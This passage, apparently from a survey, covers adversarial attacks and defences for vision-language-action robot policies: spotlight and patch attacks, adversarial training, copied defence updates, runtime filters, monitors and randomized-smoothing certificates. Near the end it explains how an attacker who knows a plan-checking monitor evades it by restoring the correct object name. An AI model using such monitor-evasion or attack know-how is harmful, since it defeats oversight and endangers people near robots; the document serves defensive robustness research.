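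RobustVLA helped more on a real arm with little data. On one task with 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials and RobustVLA in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65.0% and 95.0%. The extra demonstrations also made π0 more robust, but its success rate was still 30 percentage points below RobustVLA's.

These gains are in tolerance of ordinary disturbances, not worst-case robustness, and are mostly for types of disturbance included in training. Guo and colleagues cite pushes on the arm as an example of a disturbance left out of training, but success under those pushes rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

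Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that training on clean and disturbed inputs together is a problem because clean images teach the model to attend to fine detail, while disturbed ones teach it to ignore that detail. They train first on disturbances of growing severity and then on clean data alone. On OpenVLA, this beat training on a mixture by up to about three percentage points. The success rate rose from 47.1% to 68.1% with disturbed instructions, but only from 47.0% to 51.3% with disturbed images.

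Xie and colleagues' test on image disturbances left out of training is weak evidence for their view that visual robustness generalises poorly. Success was 68.6% both before and after adversarial training, but those disturbances had lowered the original policy's success by less than two points, so there was almost nothing to regain. Heavy random noise is a better test. Under it, the original OpenVLA completed 0.8% of tasks and their trained version completed 1.0%. RobustVLA's training, which uses stronger noise, brought OpenVLA to 60.9%. Even for random noise, the strength used in training seems to matter a great deal.

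Adversarial training can also cover sensor attacks. In the study that simulated physical attacks on robots' sensors, researchers also trained policies on the corrupted inputs and reported greater robustness with no loss of ordinary performance. The finding about ordinary performance depends on which tasks they tested.

### A policy that stopped using colour

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked robots with a spotlight. The attacker chooses the lamp's colour, brightness, height and beam width, then keeps them fixed. The search needs no access to the policy. It tries 300 settings in simulation and favours those that make the arm fail and stray far from its normal path.

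The main target was SmolVLA, a small policy built on a 500-million-parameter VLM. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, its success rate fell from 81.2% under normal light to 0.0% under the optimised spotlight. The policy had been trained only on evenly lit scenes, and random spotlights alone lowered success to 15.4%, so optimising the spotlight accounted for only a small part of the drop.

The usual remedy is to vary the colours of the training images at random. Watanabe and colleagues varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness over wide ranges, and shifted the hue by up to 180 degrees, which can make a red ball any colour. They call this adversarial training, but they chose the changes at random instead of searching for the worst ones. It worked very well in the benchmark, where the retrained policy completed 79.4% of Spatial episodes under normal light and 78.8% under the optimised spotlight.

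On grey images, the original policy's success rate fell to 0.0%, while the retrained policy's was 80.1%, the same as on colour images. The retrained policy had become robust to coloured light because it had stopped using colour. This loss does not lower scores on LIBERO, because the benchmark's tasks rarely involve objects that differ only in colour, and shape and position are enough to solve them.

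To measure the drawback, Watanabe and colleagues trained policies on a real arm to pick up a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. They also trained a version called ChromaGuard, which varies everything except the hue. Each real-robot figure comes from 80 trials.

| SmolVLA's training images | Simulation, normal light | Simulation, spotlight | Simulation, grey images | Real arm, normal light | Real arm, spotlight |
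|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Varied, including hue | 79.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Varied, hue fixed (ChromaGuard) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 95.0% | 88.8% |

In 80 trials under normal light, the policy trained with varied hues picked the right ball 39 times (48.8%) and the wrong one 37 times, as one would expect from a policy that can grasp a ball but can't tell which one to grasp. When the computer shifted the hues in a training image, the recorded movement still led to the ball that had originally been red, whatever colour it now was. Colour therefore carried almost no information about which movement was correct, and the policy learned to ignore it.

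ChromaGuard's result is strong but rests on one model. Watanabe and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5, which succeeded in 47.5% of trials under normal light with no extra training and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. All 39 failures with ChromaGuard came from picking the wrong ball. Because π0.5 picked colours at about chance level even without the defence, the experiment can't show whether ChromaGuard preserves a policy's ability to tell colours apart. On a single-ball task, where colour doesn't matter, both kinds of varied training protected both models about equally well.

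Another test with SmolVLA used red and pink, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, two properties that ChromaGuard varies. The policy kept most of its ability to tell them apart, though one might expect it to lose this distinction as it had lost hue. It succeeded in 82.5% of trials under normal light, compared with 65.0% for the original policy and 50.0% for the one trained with varied hues. Under the spotlight it reached 72.5%, and every failure involved choosing the wrong colour. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so the margins of error are wide.

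Narrowing the range of the other changes reduced ChromaGuard's success under the spotlight from 88.8% to 45.0% on the red-and-blue task, though the policy still never picked the wrong colour in normal light. The protection thus comes from varying brightness and saturation widely, while keeping hue fixed preserves the robot's ability to tell colours apart. A designer has to know in advance which visual properties the robot's tasks will depend on. Varying brightness in training might harm a robot that sorts ripe fruit by how dark it is, much as varying hue harmed the policy here.

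### When a policy has several cameras

A policy with two cameras can also become robust without getting better at seeing, by learning to rely on one view if training corrupts the other often enough. In September 2026, Waseda, Kurita and Echizen studied this general kind of failure in policies that take several camera views. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite that work for the term "view collapse", a failure that appears under adversarial training.

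Robot policies depend unevenly on their cameras even before adversarial training. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests six models with one camera's image outdated or missing. Five were more sensitive to disturbance of the wrist view, and the sixth depended more on the external camera. Which camera dominates seems to vary with the task and the training data. In *MaskVLA* (2026), a study of ordinary fine-tuning for two-armed robots, OpenVLA-OFT relied too heavily on the main camera, probably because its base model had learned from only one view. To correct this, *MaskVLA* randomly hides the main camera's image during training so that the policy has to use the others.

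Attacking one camera at a time can't detect this kind of failure. A policy that had stopped using its wrist camera would be perfectly robust to a patch in that camera's view, and its score would make the defence look successful. Patching both cameras is a harder test, and OpenVLA-OFT did well on it after EDPA fine-tuning, at least against the old patches. But a policy that used only a well-protected main view would do well there too. A test equivalent to Watanabe and colleagues' grey images would remove each camera in turn and compare the drop in score with the undefended policy's. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not report that comparison for their defended policies, so the 96.2% on Goal could come from two robust views or from one.

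## Whether a policy can inherit robustness it was not trained for

Adversarial training on a robot's own images gives some protection, but engineers have to repeat it for every new policy, which takes 50,000 training steps each time in Xu and colleagues' recipe. They could skip that work if an encoder's robustness survives when they adapt a VLM into a robot policy, which is premise 3 of the transfer argument.

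Engineers may also be able to copy robustness from a robot policy defended for one task into a policy for another. Success would not confirm premise 3, because someone would still have to run adversarial training on robot images, but the same training could serve many tasks. Researchers have tested this copying directly, in simulation and on a real arm. The evidence on whether robustness learned from web photographs carries over to robot policies is indirect, and much of it comes from image classifiers.

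### Frozen and fine-tuned networks

Computer-vision researchers faced the same question before VLAs existed. Engineers often adapt a network trained on ImageNet to another task, such as finding objects in a street scene. They can freeze the network and train only a small new part on top, called the head, or they can train every weight, which is called full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning usually gives better results on the new task.

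Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, compared frozen and fully fine-tuned networks using blur, noise, snow and other ordinary corruptions, not attacks. Frozen networks kept a good part of their robustness. In object detection, noise cut an ordinary network's score by 36%, but cut that of a network hardened against corruptions by only 16%. After full fine-tuning, the hardened networks still beat the ordinary one at finding and outlining objects, but a newer type of network with no hardening beat them both. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the ordinary network was more robust than the hardened ones.

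Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four adversarially trained networks, each with a different training budget. The network with the smallest budget was the most robust to corruptions on ImageNet but the least robust on the new tasks, so the ImageNet ranking did not predict the ranking after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate preserved more robustness but gave a less accurate detector. Similarly, one encoder later kept its robustness in LLaVA when engineers fine-tuned it at a twentieth of the normal learning rate.

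Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, studied attacks and proved when robustness has to carry over. Their classifier has the form

f(x) = W g(x)

where g(x) is the embedding and W is a matrix that turns the embedding into one score per category. Suppose an attack moves the embedding from g(x) to g(x + δ). The lead of the top category y over a rival j can shrink by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ times the distance the embedding moved, where W_y and W_j are the rows of W for the two categories. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

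‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ min over j of ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

If the top category leads its only rival by 6 points and their two rows differ by a vector of length 3, the embedding can move a distance of up to 2 without the rival overtaking the top category.

In the experiments, every image that met this condition withstood the attack, but so did many images that did not meet it. After a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 was transferred to CIFAR-10, 42.2% of images withstood the attack but only 13.4% met the condition.

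The proof covers only a linear head. It applies to the embedding after any fine-tuning, so a measurement taken beforehand is of little use if fine-tuning changes g. The table shows how fine-tuning affected classifiers that started out robust.

| Adversarial training on | New task | Frozen, unaltered | Frozen, attacked | Fine-tuned, unaltered | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 94.2% | 3.9% |
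| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (scenes) | 78.5% | 56.8% | 90.1% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 98.6% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.2% | 0% | 95.7% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image (scenes) | 91.2% | 85.3% | 93.9% | 85.8% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the CIFAR-100 network's robustness but increased the ImageNet network's on two of three tasks, where it had little robustness beforehand. Under attack, the ImageNet network's embeddings moved by an average of 1.27 for ImageNet photographs and 53.2 for Fashion-MNIST pictures, which are 28 pixels wide and had to be stretched to 256, so its stability on the photographs did not carry over to the Fashion-MNIST pictures.

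Robot camera images also differ from web photographs, though less drastically. Engineers could at least measure the embedding shift on their own robot's images before building on an encoder, since this requires no labels or robot trials.

### The missing experiment

To test premise 3 directly, researchers would harden an encoder with FARE or TeCoA, train a VLA on it in the usual way, and run complete tasks while an attacker optimises against the finished policy. They would then repeat the experiment with the ordinary encoder and compare the results. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test. An equivalent test for VLMs has existed since 2024, when Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA.

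One obstacle is that the best-known hardened encoders are versions of CLIP, while robot builders mostly use other encoders. Li and colleagues describe SigLIP as the preferred alternative, partly because it is better at fine visual distinctions, and OpenVLA combines SigLIP with DINOv2. Hardening these encoders is mainly a matter of doing the work. FARE needs no text, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes using it to harden DINO models, which have no text encoder. But OpenVLA concatenates the outputs of its two encoders, so if only one were hardened, an attacker could still target the other.

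The larger obstacle is that robot training often changes the encoder. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two policies that differ only in whether the DINOv2 encoder is frozen during training. The policy with the adjustable encoder completed 97.0% of LIBERO tasks. The frozen one completed 77.2%, no better than a policy whose encoder started from random weights (78.1%). A probe for action-relevant detail in the encoder's output explained 81% of the variation with the adjusted encoder and 24% with the frozen one. Freezing the encoder may hurt a seven-billion-parameter VLA less than it hurts these compact policies, but OpenVLA's developers also found that adjusting theirs was crucial.

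A builder who freezes a hardened encoder may therefore make the policy fail an additional fifth of its tasks, and probably more, since hardened encoders already lose some of the fine detail that a gripper needs. Fine-tuning the encoder instead may remove the protection. According to Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA's training adjusts the whole model using a loss on the action tokens alone, so the loss doesn't reward embeddings for staying stable under attack. Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA lost protection when its encoder could change, even though their training included attacks.

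Swapping in a robust encoder afterwards would not solve this problem. The swap worked in LLaVA because FARE's encoder produces features close to those of the encoder it replaces. If a robot policy has fine-tuned its encoder, the rest of the policy relies on the fine-tuned features, which a hardened copy of the public SigLIP would not reproduce. Engineers would have to run FARE on each policy's own encoder, much as Xu and colleagues do with patches. Premise 3 was supposed to make this per-policy work unnecessary.

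### The nearest thing to a test

The closest published work is on world models, networks that predict how a scene will change if a robot takes a given action. In a world model, an encoder embeds the camera image, and a predictor takes that embedding and an action and outputs the next embedding. A planner can try out many action sequences in the model and carry out the best one.

Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, attacked world models with faint changes to the image. In one attack, they search for the altered image whose embedding is closest to that of a different scene, so the planner starts from the wrong situation. The other makes the model predict the wrong consequences for each action, for example treating "stop" as "speed up". They then hardened the encoders with an adaptation of FARE. They report significant gains in robustness across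 four families of world model, including NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, and the systems that relied on the models' predictions also benefited.

So encoder robustness can carry over to a system that acts. But the result falls short of premise 3 in one important respect, because Rathbun and colleagues trained the encoders on images from the tasks after ImageNet photographs proved unsuitable. An encoder that must be hardened on the robot's own images is closer to the adversarial training described in the previous section than to an off-the-shelf part.

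They also prove that later components cannot make up for an encoder that lacks robustness. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture of a bowl on the left and a picture of a bowl on the right, both within the budget, so that the two get the same embedding. Whatever comes after the encoder has to give the same output for both, and that output is wrong for at least one. The same reasoning applies to a VLA that gets its information about the bowl only through the encoder, so changing only the language model or the action head cannot stop such an attack.

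### Why a stable embedding is not enough

The proof makes a robust encoder necessary. It doesn't make one sufficient, and a short calculation shows why. Let z be the embedding of the unaltered image and z′ that of the attacked one, and let a and a′ be the resulting actions. Then

‖a′ − a‖ ≤ L · ‖z′ − z‖

where L is the sensitivity of everything after the encoder, the largest factor by which it can magnify a shift. The classifier condition of Nern and colleagues is the same inequality for a head so simple that L can be read off its weights.

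Suppose hardening the encoder reduces the embedding shift from 10 to 1, and L is the most the action can change per unit of embedding shift. With L = 0.02, the largest possible action shift falls from 0.2 to 0.02, which would barely affect the arm's movement. With the same hardened encoder but L = 2, it falls from 20 to 2, which is still enough to ruin any movement because each number in an action only ranges from −1 to 1.

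Nobody knows L precisely for any real VLA. Trinh and colleagues calculated a worst case of about 856 for OpenVLA-OFT's action head by multiplying together the largest magnification of each layer. At that value, a shift of 0.001 in the head's input could move the action by 0.86. But when they added random noise to the camera images, the action of the whole policy moved by only 0.56 times the noise level. The true sensitivity to an attack lies somewhere between these two figures. RD-VLA was the most fragile of their three policies even though its final layer shrinks its input to a tenth or less, so the magnification happens in earlier layers.

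Under attack, RD-VLA's measured action shift was about 49 times the budget ε, or roughly 1.5 at ε = 8/255 (49 × 0.031). The random command noise that brought all three policies down to a success rate of 9% or less had a standard deviation of 0.5 on six values, so its typical length was 0.5 × √6, or about 1.2. The attack caused a larger error than that at every step, and RD-VLA completed no tasks.

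The figure of 49 is the shift at 8/255 divided by that budget, not a constant slope, so it does not reliably predict the shift at other budgets. A slope of 49 would give a shift of 0.77 at 4/255, but the measured shift was 1.51, almost the same as the 1.54 at 8/255. By 4/255, the attack had already shifted the action about as far as it could.

Other policies show a milder form of the same saturation. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, found that PGD shifted OpenVLA's action by 0.72 at 2/255 and by 0.92 at 16/255, so an attacker with eight times the budget gained only 28%. DeepThinkVLA's action moved by 0.52 under FGSM at 2/255 and by 1.03 at 32/255. (The two papers scale actions differently, so only the trend within each is comparable.)

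Because attack damage can saturate, a partly robust encoder may do little to protect some robot policies. If hardening an encoder helped RD-VLA as much as halving the attacker's budget from 8/255 to 4/255, the policy's actions would be nearly as wrong as before and its success rate would still be zero. OpenVLA-OFT and DeepThinkVLA would gain more, since both did noticeably better at 4/255 than at 8/255.

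Tai also proves a ceiling that applies to any policy that sees the world through an encoder φ:

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I( φ(X); φ(X̃) )

Capability is how much information the policy's actions carry about the expert's, and robustness is roughly how much its actions under attack carry about its actions without one. H(A*) is the uncertainty in the expert's actions, and the last term is the information that the embedding of the attacked image X̃ carries about the embedding of the original X. A hardened encoder can raise the ceiling by raising that last term. For OpenVLA at 8/255, the ceiling was between 86 and 142 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while its capability was around 7.5. Despite the paper's title, current policies are so far below the ceiling that it does not force them to trade capability for robustness. It also cannot be used to determine whether a given encoder will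 protect a given robot.

### Copying a defence from one task to another

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, whose tests of EDPA fine-tuning appeared in the previous section, ran those tests mainly as a baseline for a different idea. They take a policy trained for one LIBERO suite, with encoder weights θ, and the same policy after EDPA fine-tuning, with encoder weights θᴿ. The difference

Δ = θᴿ − θ

is a list with one number per weight, recording how far the adversarial training moved it. They call this the defence update. They then add Δ to the encoder of a policy trained for another suite and leave the rest of that policy alone. The new policy never trains on an attacked image, and the addition takes no training steps at all.

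Updates built from the Spatial and Object suites were added to OpenVLA-OFT policies for Goal and Long. With patches in both camera views, the undefended Goal policy completed 22.2% of its episodes, compared with 87.2% with the Spatial update and 80.0% with the Object update. On Long, success rose from 10.0% to 68.6% with the Spatial update and 60.6% with the Object update. Success without a patch fell by one to four percentage points.

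Averaging the two defences' weight updates gave worse results than using the Spatial update alone. Zhang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Treated as vectors with one dimension per weight, the two updates had an average length of 10.6 and a cosine similarity of only 0.094, so they were almost at right angles. The average of two such vectors is shorter than either, and here its length was 7.84.

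Their remedy is to keep the direction of the average and restore its length:

Δ_new = ( r / ‖Δ̄‖ ) · Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average update and r is the mean length of the source updates. The factor here is 10.6 / 7.84, or about 1.35. The table shows success with no patch, with patches made for the undefended policy, and with new patches optimised against each defended policy.

| Encoder of the target policy | Goal, no patch | Goal, old patches | Goal, new patches | Long, no patch | Long, old patches | Long, new patches |
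|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update added | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average added | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Rescaled average added | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

Against the old patches, the rescaled average comes close to fine-tuning the target policy (96.2% on Goal and 85.2% on Long). Against new patches, it reaches 81.2% on Goal and 46.6% on Long, compared with 85.4% and 43.8% for task-specific fine-tuning. The small lead on Long is within the noise of 500 attempts. The new patches are the fairer test, and they roughly halve the Long policy's success.

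The length of the update matters a good deal. Of the other factors Zhang and colleagues tried, 1.25 and 1.41 did nearly as well as 1.35, and the differences are too small to show that their formula finds the best value. A factor of 2, which adds both updates at full strength, cut success against the old patches to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and success without a patch to 86.4% and 76.8%.

They also tried keeping only the half of the encoder's blocks where the two updates agreed best. Even when rescaled to the same length as the full average, this partial update gave 89.4% and 70.6%, both below the full average's results. Evidently, the blocks where the updates agreed less also provide some protection.

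The cosine of 0.094 between the two updates is far larger than chance would produce, because OpenVLA's encoder has about 600 million weights and two random vectors in that many dimensions would have a cosine within about 0.0001 of zero. The updates probably share a component that protects against EDPA patches in general, alongside larger parts specific to each task. If so, averaging shrinks the task-specific parts and leaves the shared part intact, and rescaling then makes the shared part about a third stronger than in either original update. This is a guess, but it would explain why the rescaled average outperforms both.

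### What a copied defence leaves out

A copied defence stops the attacks that the original stopped, but apparently no others. Zhang and colleagues showed this on the original OpenVLA with AGSD, the patch attack that draws the policy's attention onto the patch. With updates copied from EDPA fine-tuning, the Goal policy completed 59.2% of episodes under EDPA patches but only 2.0% under AGSD. With updates copied from SARF, a defence that also stabilises attention, it completed 72.4% and 71.8% respectively. The Long policy followed the same pattern, completing 0.8% of episodes under AGSD with the EDPA updates and 43.2% with the SARF updates.

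The rescaled average also made π0 more robust. Under EDPA patches, π0 completed 89.8% of Goal episodes and 71.4% of Long ones, compared with 49.6% and 32.8% undefended, although its success on Long without a patch fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. Both of π0's source updates started from the same undefended model, which apparently handled all four suites, so the experiment shows that adversarial training on some of a policy's tasks helps with its other tasks. This is an easier case than moving a defence between separately trained policies.

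On the PiPER arm, Zhang and colleagues gave each of the four tasks the updates from two others.

| Task | No patch, undefended | Printed patch, undefended | One copied update | Rescaled average | Task's own fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 22% | 28% | 47% | 50% |
| Stack a cube | 64% | 18% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 42% |
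| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

The rescaled average recovered a little over half of the success lost to the patch, almost as much as fine-tuning on the task itself. One copied update added only seven points, far less than in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also report no trials of the defended policies without a patch, so the updates' effect on ordinary success with this arm is unknown. In simulation, the updates lowered ordinary success by up to ten points, depending on the policy and the update.

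The method also needs the source and target encoders to have the same architecture and the same starting weights. Adding an update from one network to another makes sense only if corresponding weights do the same job in both. Networks that start from different random weights can learn the same skill but arrange it differently internally, so an update from one would probably disrupt the other. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues never moved an update between OpenVLA and π0. The requirement is less restrictive because many builders start from the same public model, but a defence for one family of policies does not protect another.

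They also did not try moving a defence to a different robot. Every simulated policy controlled the same arm in similar scenes, and every real trial used the same PiPER arm.

The same arithmetic would allow a version of the missing experiment that takes little compute. Researchers could harden the public SigLIP and DINOv2 networks on web photographs, subtract the original weights from the hardened ones, and add the difference to the encoder of an existing OpenVLA policy. The hardened networks and the policy's encoder would have the same starting weights, and the policy could keep whatever its encoder had learned from robot data. Nobody appears to have tried this.

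## Filters, monitors and certificates that act while the robot runs

Adversarial training and copied defence updates change the weights of a policy's encoder. Engineers can instead add a safeguard that works during the task. A filter removes suspicious content from the picture or from the numbers the encoder computes from it. A monitor raises an alarm when the policy seems to be going wrong. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given property of the output. These safeguards don't depend on premise 3 of the transfer argument, because they don't need an encoder whose robustness survives robot training. But they have to act before the arm has moved too far.

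### How quickly a safeguard has to act

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how much harm a patch does before it is removed. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Long suite with an EDPA patch, which disrupts the encoder, in both camera views. They removed the patch at set times and let the same policy continue with clean images, comparing only episodes that would have succeeded without the patch. When the patch had disturbed the arm for one action chunk, 70.7% of these episodes still succeeded. After five chunks, or two seconds, 36.2% did.

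In a control test, the arm received random errors of the same size as those the patch had caused, and 89.9% of episodes were still recoverable after five chunks. When the errors always pointed in one random direction, 87.0% were. The size and persistence of the errors therefore explain only a small part of the damage. The patch seems to drive the arm into positions that are unusually hard to recover from. A filter that removed the patch perfectly but needed two seconds to find it would save about a third of the attacked episodes.

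### Editing the camera picture

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, built a filter called BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"), which needs no access to the policy's weights. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the first camera image and lists the objects and surfaces that are irrelevant to the task. A segmentation model, which finds the outlines of named objects, locates them in the picture.
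2. The program blurs each irrelevant object in turn and runs the policy again. If the blur shifts the planned movement by more than two millimetres, the policy is sensitive to that object.
3. An image-editing model paints over the objects that passed this test and leaves the others in place.

On a real arm, OpenVLA put an aubergine into a pot in every trial when the toy kitchen was tidy. Adding irrelevant objects such as lids and a plate lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points. With Octo, a smaller policy, painting over every irrelevant object worked less well than painting over only the ones that affected the policy. Octo's training images contained clutter, so an unnaturally bare table may have resembled them less than a cluttered one.

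The process takes about two seconds, not counting GPT-4o, while Octo and OpenVLA can make 13 and 6 decisions per second on the same graphics card. Hancock and colleagues chose which objects to edit once, at the start of each attempt, and tested only scenes in which nothing else moved and the clutter was ordinary kitchenware. An attacker could put a patch on the object that the robot has to pick up, and GPT-4o would not list that object as irrelevant.

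*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) presents a filter designed specifically for patches. The filter looks for image regions that hold the policy's attention for a long time, discounting the arm and gripper, whose positions it can calculate. It then tries nine edits on each remaining region, such as greying it out or filling it in from its surroundings. It favours the edit that most reduces the policy's attention to that region and leaves the policy confident about its next action.

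They tested the filter on OpenVLA against patches from the first systematic attack on VLAs. The table also includes PAD, a patch filter that other researchers built for image recognition.

| Filter | Success without a patch | Success with a patch | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 0.0% | 0.27 s |
| PAD | not tested | 40.8% | 2.42 s |
| RECLAIM | 67.5% | 52.9% | 0.55 s |

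RECLAIM's average time is misleading for a real arm. The program chooses an edit once every 20 steps, which takes 5.9 seconds, and reuses it on the other 19 in almost no time. A real arm would have to pause for about six seconds or keep moving without a new choice. Choosing more often would not help, because success fell to 4.2% when Zhu and colleagues made the program choose at every step.

The filter also lowers success when there is no adversarial patch to remove. On the Long suite without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%. That is only four episodes out of 20, but success also fell by 25 points with a plain grey patch and with a scrambled one, in 60 episodes each, so the loss is probably real. Zhu and colleagues made all their patches in advance, without optimising them against the filter. JPEG compression protected less well once Tae and Lee optimised DRIFT patches against it, and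 the same might happen with RECLAIM.

### Filtering the numbers inside the policy

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the filter after the encoder. They traced much of the damage from noisy pictures to the projector, and replaced it with

Z = MLP(X) + tanh(λ) · F(X)

Here X is the encoder's output, MLP is an ordinary projector and F is the filter. With λ = 0.3, the filter's output has a weight of about 0.29. The embedding of each image square is a list of numbers, called channels, and F compares these channels. Channels that vary together across the picture probably describe an object, while random noise in one channel is mostly unrelated to the others, so F reduces it. The ordinary projector stays because F also removes fine detail that a gripper needs.

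Adding the filter to an existing robot means retraining its policy, which Fu and colleagues did without using corrupted images. Under the strongest level of blur, noise, fog and similar disturbances, their half-billion-parameter policy completed 67% of LIBERO tasks on average, compared with 40% for the same design with an ordinary projector. Both completed about 96% on clean images. When they smeared oil on a real robot's lens, pick-and-place success fell by 10 percentage points with the filter and 30 without it, over ten trials each.

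They did not test attacks, and the principle gives little reason to expect protection against them. Random noise is unrelated to the objects in the picture, but an attacker can choose changes that move the object-related channels together.

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a patch in the policy's activations, without changing its trained weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature rose whenever a patch appeared. Their defence subtracts part of that feature, but only when a simple detector reports a patch. The detector flagged 82% to 85% of patched images and under 1% of clean ones.

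Even so, success rose only from 26.0% to 32.4% for π0.5 when a patch appeared ten times per attempt, and from 6.2% to 7.6% for SmolVLA. When Horiba and colleagues replaced the detector with perfect knowledge of when the patch was present, π0.5 reached 29.2%, no better than with the detector, so the weak part is the suppression. Constant suppression without the detector cut π0.5's success on clean pictures from 54.4% to 35.2%.

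### Monitors that stop the robot

A monitor condenses what the robot has recorded so far into one score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the moment of detection as

T_δ = the first time t at which s(τ_t) > δ

where τ_t is the record of images and actions up to time t, s is the score and δ is the threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but also stops more attempts that would have succeeded. The share of successful attempts that the monitor stops is its false-positive rate.

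*OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the policy attends to the right object. In tests with four policies, it stopped 87% to 100% of failing attempts and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The failures came from reworded instructions, not attacks, and the monitor mostly missed attempts in which the policy attended to the right object but the arm fumbled it. The median stop came after 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the policy. Under a patch like the one Wu and colleagues used, an alarm would usually come too late to save the task, though it might still prevent an accident.

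Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor against an attacker who knew how it worked. The monitor checks the plan that DeepThinkVLA writes before it acts. Half of the score depends on whether the plan names the same object as the instruction, although they call the monitor a check of plan against action. The other half depends on the direction of movement, the state of the gripper and whether the plan is well formed.

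The monitor's detection score is its AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker replaced the object named in the plan with a random one, the AUC was 0.996. When the attacker then put the correct name back into the corrupted plan, the AUC fell to 0.493. The share of attacked plans that the monitor flagged fell from 98.9% to 5.5%, slightly below its false-alarm rate of 6.3%, but the attack disrupted the task as much as before.

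Those figures are for an attacker who can edit the plan inside the robot's software. The monitor was weak against altered images, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.69 under FGSM. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the plan and the action coming from the same altered embedding, so that both go wrong together.

Adding a check for unusual movements never raised task success under attack, and it couldn't have, because the scoring counts every stopped attempt as a failure. The share of failing attempts that the monitor stopped is a more useful measure. Under PGD at 8/255, an equal mix of the two checks stopped 27.7% of attempts, and success fell from 49.8% to 42.2%. So of every 100 attempts, the monitor stopped about 20 that would have failed and about 8 that would have succeeded, or roughly two in five of the failures and 15% of the successes. That might be acceptable for an arm working near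 people, but it doesn't help the robot complete the task.

### Certificates for classifiers

The results for filters and monitors hold only for the attacks researchers tried, while a certificate holds for every attack within its limit, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for classifiers in 2019, takes a vote. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a share p of more than half, no change to the picture shorter than

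R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Length is again the square root of the summed squared changes. The method works because a small shift in the original picture barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a few votes.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.58 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in OpenVLA's input image, that is less than 0.5/255 per value. Noise at 8/255 can have a length of 12, and a 50 by 50 patch a length of about 43, so this certificate would cover neither.

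The method is also slow. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the program estimates a safe lower bound, traditionally from 10,000 to 100,000 copies of each picture. Extra copies add less and less to the certified radius. If every copy gets the same label, 100 copies certify a radius of 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 copies certify 3.8σ.

In September 2025, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, adapted the method to models that answer in sentences, where almost every answer could be a different label. They add an oracle, for instance another language model, that sorts the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless" or into groups with the same meaning. The oracle may make mistakes. If it errs with probability ε and the lower bound on the winning class's observed share is q, the corrected bound is

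p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For q = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, p is 0.97. When q is above one half, the correction never lowers the bound, so q itself is a safe bound even if the oracle's error rate is unknown, as long as that rate is below one half.

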